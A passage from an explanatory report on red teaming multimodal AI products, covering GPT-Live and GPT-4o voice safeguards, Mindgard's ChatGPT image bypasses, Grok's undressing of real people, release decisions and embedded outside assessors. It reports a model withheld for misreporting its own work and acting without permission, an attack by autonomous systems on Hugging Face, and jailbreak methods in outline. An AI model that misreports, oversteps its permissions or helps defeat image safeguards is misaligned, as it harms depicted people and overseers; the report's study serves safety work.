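A language model can do the second step, as in Anthropic's election testing, but having so many variations makes the fifth step harder. Suppose the team makes 1,000 variations of one recording, trains on 800 and tests on the other 200. The model could pass by learning to handle that one trick, because the test cases are near copies of the training examples. A better test would use interruptions that a different tester found and that the team never used in training. Any developer that uses the same findings for training and testing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, needs to guard against this overlap.

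Tests also change. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had configured the earlier run wrongly. The same day it said it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it reported the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. A developer that changes a test has to run the old model again, or it can't tell whether the model or the test caused a different score.

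OpenAI took a related precaution with GPT-Live, comparing it with the latest versions of the older voice models instead of using their scores from launch. The baseline is therefore the product people were using just before the switch, including any fixes made since that product launched.

### Checking what the fix broke

Testing permitted counterparts of the prohibited requests shows whether a fix has made the model refuse too much. Suppose that new training cuts violations on prohibited requests from 5 to 1 percent but raises refusals of similar permitted requests from 3 to 8 percent. Whether the fix is worthwhile depends partly on how common each kind of request is. If permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones by 20 to 1, then for every 1,000 prohibited requests the fix prevents 40 violations and causes 1,000 extra refusals.

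Whether preventing one violation justifies 25 unnecessary refusals depends on the violation. It probably does for a sexual deepfake of a real person and probably doesn't for a rude joke. The team should set the limit on unnecessary refusals before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to defend a particular fix.

A good fix can improve both figures, as GPT-4o's training on speaker identification did. The voice classifier was less successful. It unnecessarily disconnected some conversations in languages other than English, which OpenAI classed as a problem of product quality and usability. It is also a problem of fairness, because a safeguard meant to protect everyone caused more disruption for people who didn't speak English.

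When retesting a fix, testers should repeat the original attack and look for new ways to cause the same violation. They should also recheck areas that were fine before, because training can weaken behaviour that nobody meant to change. For GPT-Live, those areas would include voice cloning and impersonation, where the model complied with policy before any fix.

The team also needs enough replays to tell a working fix from luck. If the interrupted refusal originally failed 20 percent of the time, there is an 11 percent chance of getting ten clean replays even if the fix did nothing. Fourteen clean replays reduce that chance to about 4 percent. For a failure that originally happened 2 percent of the time, the team would need 149 clean replays to get the chance below 5 percent.

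### GPT-Live's priorities and results

Early red teaming of GPT-Live led OpenAI to prioritize sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The company tested its fixes in two further rounds and concluded in the system card that they were "robust". It gave no violation rates for any round, so readers have to rely on the separate voice tests.

Of the three priorities, scores for self-harm improved in both tests, but scores for emotional reliance improved in only one. GPT-Live-1's score for sexual content rose sharply on the synthetic prompts, but only from 0.96 to 0.97 on users' recordings, where there was little room to improve. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini's score fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on the same recordings, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

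These scores compare the released model with the older product, so they mix the effect of the fixes with every other difference between the two models. To measure the fixes directly, OpenAI would have to give the same prompts to the released model and to the early version that had no safety training. Still, the results for emotional reliance are a reason to doubt that "robust" applies equally to all three priorities.

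### Safeguards that act during a call

GPT-Live's live safeguards suit different situations. Steering the model towards a safer answer is the least disruptive option if the conversation is only drifting in a bad direction. A spoken safety message that interrupts the answer can reach someone who is driving or has the phone in a pocket. Support resources shown as text stay on the screen, so the user doesn't have to remember a phone number. Ending the call is for higher-risk cases.

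For voice conversations about self-harm, OpenAI adapted the support that ChatGPT already offered in text, including access to crisis helplines vetted by experts. Parents can decide whether their teenager may use voice, and parents with linked accounts may receive a notification of signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent. Separate automated monitors can interrupt and end calls about biological or chemical threats.

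When the system ends a call, someone who wants help with a weapon loses a source of information, but someone who is thinking about suicide may feel rejected in a crisis. Testers should therefore check what the user hears just before the call ends and whether the helpline details remain on the screen. Neither the system card nor the launch post specifies which conversations are serious enough for the system to hang up.

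#### Deciding when someone has finished speaking

GPT-Live handles speech as a continuous stream, but Uberti and Malkani explain that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still need separate turns. A server therefore divides the conversation into messages, using partial transcripts and the timing of the speech. The latest message is provisional, and its words, timing and speaker can change as more audio arrives. The server makes it final once one person has been speaking long enough to be identified with reasonable confidence.

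Any safety check that depends on the transcript can therefore act too early or too late. If it acts on a provisional message, it might react to "how do I kill" before the user adds "the engine". If it waits ten seconds for the final message, the user could hear about 25 words of a bad answer. The server could also attribute the user's words to the model, so a check might mistake a forbidden request for a forbidden answer. OpenAI checks inputs and outputs during the conversation, but Uberti and Malkani don't say which version of the transcript the checks use.

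Testers can measure the delay by playing the system a request that should trigger a safeguard and counting the words between the start of the violation and when the voice stops. They should include conversations in which both sides talk at once, because those are the hardest to divide. OpenAI's red teaming of GPT-Live couldn't measure the delay because these safeguards were off.

### Who decides on release

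Someone has to decide whether the remaining failures are acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the procedure for the most severe risks. A group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the framework's "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In May 2026, OpenAI added a governance framework describing how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. This second framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

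Most findings from multimodal red teaming fall outside these categories. The advisory group reviewed GPT-Live and concluded that neither model, without help from the models behind it, could plausibly reach the High level for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. That conclusion has no bearing on whether GPT-Live-1's score for emotional reliance was good enough. OpenAI called the decline on users' recordings slight and announced at launch that it would monitor emotional reliance over the long term. It didn't say who had accepted the result or what score would have stopped the launch.

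Releasing the new model was defensible. Keeping the old one would have left people with a product that did much worse on illicit behaviour and self-harm, and the new model's apparent decline may have been due to chance. The argument for waiting is that monitoring can detect emotional dependence only after some users have developed it.

OpenAI also released GPT-4o in 2024 with known weaknesses. The model's safeguards against the effects of background noise, interruptions and requests to repeat false claims were undeveloped or unfinished. OpenAI said that it enforced usage policies banning deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Enforcement may deter users who want the model to spread conspiracy theories, but it doesn't help users when background noise makes the model less reliable.

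In 2024, Anthropic recommended that policymakers encourage companies to tie red teaming to clear conditions for developing and releasing new models. Google ran separate governance tests of Veo 3, so the people who approve a release don't have to rely only on evidence from the people who built the model. Microsoft's model card for MAI-Image-2.6 has no violation rates, so readers can't tell how many failures the company knew about when it released the model.

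### Releases that findings stopped or narrowed

In September 2026, OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI had dropped the release and would work on the safety of later models instead.

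The comparison with the predecessor was important because a company can't decide whether to release a model from its rate of dishonest answers alone. Releasing a model that is clearly less honest than the version already in use, however, is hard to justify.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. It had also limited staff use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage and describes a six-week delay to the release. According to Ortutay's Associated Press report, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the delay was to training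 and would last at least six weeks, and no specific incident had caused it. The quoted passage confirms the pause in releases but does not give its length.

Neither company attributed its decision to a failure involving pictures or voices. The clearest examples for multimodal products are restrictions on features, such as the ban on singing in the GPT-4o alpha and the limits on uploading pictures of people to Sora 2. A company loses less by switching off one feature than by postponing a whole product, so it can act on a finding that wouldn't justify a delay. It may also face pressure to switch the feature back on. OpenAI has promised to reassess GPT-Live's cybersecurity safeguards before it gives the voice models more tools.

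### What system cards disclose

The GPT-4o card is a useful model for reporting findings. For each of the main voice risks, OpenAI described the problem and the fix, usually with a test result, and then listed problems it hadn't solved. For example, the card shows that the company had a tested safeguard against voice imitation but only anecdotal evidence about the effect of background noise.

The GPT-Live card has more results on ordinary policy categories but much less detail on individual findings. It does disclose the two declines, in emotional reliance for GPT-Live-1 and in sexual content for GPT-Live-1 mini. The launch post says only that GPT-Live did as well as or better than the older system in nearly all areas, so only the card shows where it did worse.

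Developers have good reason to withhold the exact prompts that worked, especially if the flaw still exists. They could still publish the type of violation, its severity, the fix, and the rates of violation and over-refusal before and after the fix. For an unsolved problem, they could add who accepted the risk and what result would make them restrict or withdraw the feature.

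## What testing before release has missed

In late 2025 and 2026, users and outside researchers got ChatGPT and Grok to produce sexual and violent images that the developers later tried to block. Comparing each failure with what the company had tested, or could have tested, gives some idea of whether more red teaming would have prevented it.

### Violent and sexualised images from ChatGPT

On 1 January 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British security start-up, found a way around ChatGPT's safeguards that let them make images of real and invented people in sexualised positions. *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (Mindgard, 2026) records that the company told OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. In June, Mindgard showed the BBC a new image it had made by a different method.

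By then Mindgard had found a second weakness. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, the researchers slightly changed a prompt that people were sharing for its funny results. ChatGPT responded with gory images, sexualised images and some that were both, although the prompt didn't specify a subject. The people in them were AI-generated adults. Mindgard reported this to OpenAI in May and got an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but small changes to the prompt still produced worrying images.

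ChatGPT had several safeguards at the time, including automated checks and human review. The BBC named the language model, GPT-5.4, but not the image generator. If it was Images 2.0, OpenAI had already found in its April tests that a little under 1 percent of the pictures made from adversarial prompts broke the rules and passed both checks. Mindgard's finding is compatible with that figure, because one prompt can get past the checks often even when the average over thousands of pictures is low. The BBC did not report a success rate, and Mindgard sells red teaming, so it benefits from publicity about failures. But BBC journalists saw some of the images and how the researchers had prompted the model.

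Better testing could plausibly have caught both problems. Testers of the first Sora had found in 2024 that people could turn harmless uploads into sexual deepfakes, so OpenAI knew about that risk. The second problem was harder to predict, since the joke prompt may not have been popular when OpenAI tested the generator, but testers could still have tried requests that didn't specify a subject. After Mindgard's report in May, OpenAI had a working example and could have generated variations and tested each one many times against the fix.

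The same prompt also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it in July. Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. Grok's developer, which Axios calls SpaceXAI, didn't respond to a request for comment.

### Sexualised images of real people from Grok

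Grok's larger failure came around the turn of the year, when people used its account on the social network X to undress real people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, according to Computer Weekly. It found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. A person in a swimsuit isn't necessarily a violation, and posts that mention Grok aren't a sample of everything it generates. Still, the figures suggest that the problem wasn't confined to a few determined attackers.

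The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it noted that X had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes gaps in these measures, which reportedly covered the public Grok account but not the Grok Assistant on X and relied partly on blocking by location. On the morning of 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear.

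Testers could have found this failure with very little effort by submitting a photograph of a clothed volunteer with a plain request in each place where people could use Grok. It therefore seems likely that the company either didn't test the feature adequately or knew what it would do and released it anyway, though X's fix doesn't show which.

Ofcom's investigation into X may clarify whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, one of the questions listed in SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The investigation doesn't establish that X broke the law. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) set out the limits of the UK's Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* describes a parallel inquiry by the UK's data protection regulator and similar investigations in the European Union and California.

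Lawsuits contain more serious allegations. *When "Virtual" Abuse Has Real Victims* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes an August 2026 complaint by a woman whose abuser filmed her as a small child. She alleges that Grok has generated new abuse images of her, and that xAI by default trains its models on public X posts and Grok's own outputs. Her lawyers also allege that xAI, in its instructions to Grok, said that words such as "teenage" don't necessarily mean someone is underage and placed no restrictions on dark or violent sexual fiction about adults. Jankowicz, who campaigns against deepfake abuse and has been a victim of it, presents the plaintiff's side. Axios had already mentioned another lawsuit over Grok in July, also about sexual images of children.

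If the allegation about xAI's instructions is true, that part of the failure was a policy decision. Red teamers could have reported the results, but someone would still have had to decide that the results were unacceptable.

### False claims in ChatGPT Voice

Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, its testers found that the model could repeat false information aloud. OpenAI's safeguards against this were unfinished at release, and ChatGPT Voice still repeated some false claims when NewsGuard audited it in 2026.

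The product had since changed, so the auditors may have found a different weakness with the same result. More red teaming would have helped little here, because OpenAI already knew about this kind of failure and had to decide how much of it to tolerate.

### Why these failures reached users

The table gives the most likely causes. They are partly guesswork, because they depend on what each company tested and decided, and outsiders mostly see the results.

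| Cause | Example | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Untested use | The altered joke prompt in ChatGPT | Testing popular harmless prompts with small changes |
| Product change after testing | Possibly Grok's image editing, depending on what Ofcom finds | A new test for each new feature |
| Too few attempts | A prompt that Grok refuses several times before it complies | Many runs of each prompt |
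| Known risk accepted | False claims in voice answers | A fix, or a limit on failures that the company sets before release |
| No adequate testing | Possibly Grok's image editing | A few plain requests |

OpenAI knew that people might make sexual deepfakes from uploaded photographs, but when it fixed the method that Mindgard had reported, it apparently missed another way to make them.

The right fix depends on why a model was released with a flaw. More testers would help with untested uses, and more computing would help with prompts that work only occasionally. Neither would help if a manager had seen the results and approved the release. The company would then need to change who makes the decision or what standard they apply.

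### Criticism of red teaming as assurance

A company can truthfully say that experts spent three months red teaming an image editor without disclosing whether any of them tried to undress a person in a photograph. This problem underlies the charge of "security theater". AI Lab Watch makes a similar complaint about tests for dangerous capabilities in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. The complaint also applies to some accounts of content testing, such as Microsoft's model card for MAI-Image-2.6, which has no violation rates.

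Companies also control much of what outsiders can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside assessors, who test models or review the company's methods. Under these contracts, assessors must get written approval before publishing, and the results of tests on unreleased models are confidential. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after this review. OpenAI distinguishes these assessments from red teaming, so red teamers may work under different terms. Readers can't tell from the published reports whether the company refused to approve others.

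In September 2026, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense when publication would help people copy an attack, but it needs a deadline so that a company can't postpone bad news indefinitely.

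Testers may also depend on the company for money and access. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results, but an assessor who wants to work on the next model still has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company.

Personal connections can create similar pressure. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

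METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In a review of one of the company's risk reports, METR (2026) wrote that, based only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with a main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development was very low. METR eventually agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. This suggests that METR can find fault with Anthropic's evidence despite the ties between them. It is a weaker answer to the point about authority, since Anthropic could ignore the criticism.

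#### The developers' reply

Developers don't claim that testing before release can catch everything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes layers of protection from early research to monitoring after release. Rumman Chowdhury, an outside expert from Humane Intelligence, told the BBC the task was "mountainous", because people find more sophisticated attacks as the protections improve. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every AI system it tested.

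A failure that affects one picture in a million would occur thousands of times a week in OpenAI's products, but a test of 10,000 pictures would have only about a 1 percent chance of including it. No realistic amount of testing before release would reliably find a failure that rare.

This is a good defence against the charge that a company should have found every rare failure. It doesn't excuse Grok's image editing, where a few plain requests would probably have revealed the problem, and it only partly excuses OpenAI's handling of Mindgard's second finding. A company that expects to discover some failures after release needs to respond quickly to people who report them, but OpenAI sent Mindgard an automated reply.

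### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have begun to let some outsiders see more of their internal work. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic made a similar commitment that month.

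Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started to receive such access. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR evaluators work at Anthropic, and the company can't veto their published conclusions.

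Anthropic can remove confidential information, which was a major limitation of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

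On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, Goodfire studies models' internal workings, and Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates how models behave.

| Assessor | Subject at OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with possible redactions |
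| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | One report, covering released models only |

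Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the team's publication terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

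Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted report goes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The most important restriction for testing before release is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If OpenAI abandoned a model because of what Transluce found, the public might never see the finding.

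NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

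Goodfire's independence is a particular concern. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the offer. Contract work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it provides less independent evidence for the public.

#### What the assessors don't cover

None of the four announced projects at OpenAI covers sexual images, deepfakes or other content violations, and none mentions speech, images or video. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest, since a voice model could manipulate a listener, but Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests in general. METR's published reviews of Anthropic deal with risks such as AI-automated research. These assessors may well find important problems, but they probably wouldn't have caught the image failures in ChatGPT or Grok.

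The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). But the requirement concerns "systemic risk", so a company could comply without letting an outsider test whether its image editor undresses people.

Part of the argument for embedded assessors also applies to content violations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the final version of a model can't judge the procedures around it, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does such work, but Grok's incomplete fix and Mindgard's automated reply were both problems of procedure. An assessor inside an image company could check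 whether a restriction applies everywhere people can use the model, read reports from users and researchers, and measure how long the company takes to act on them.
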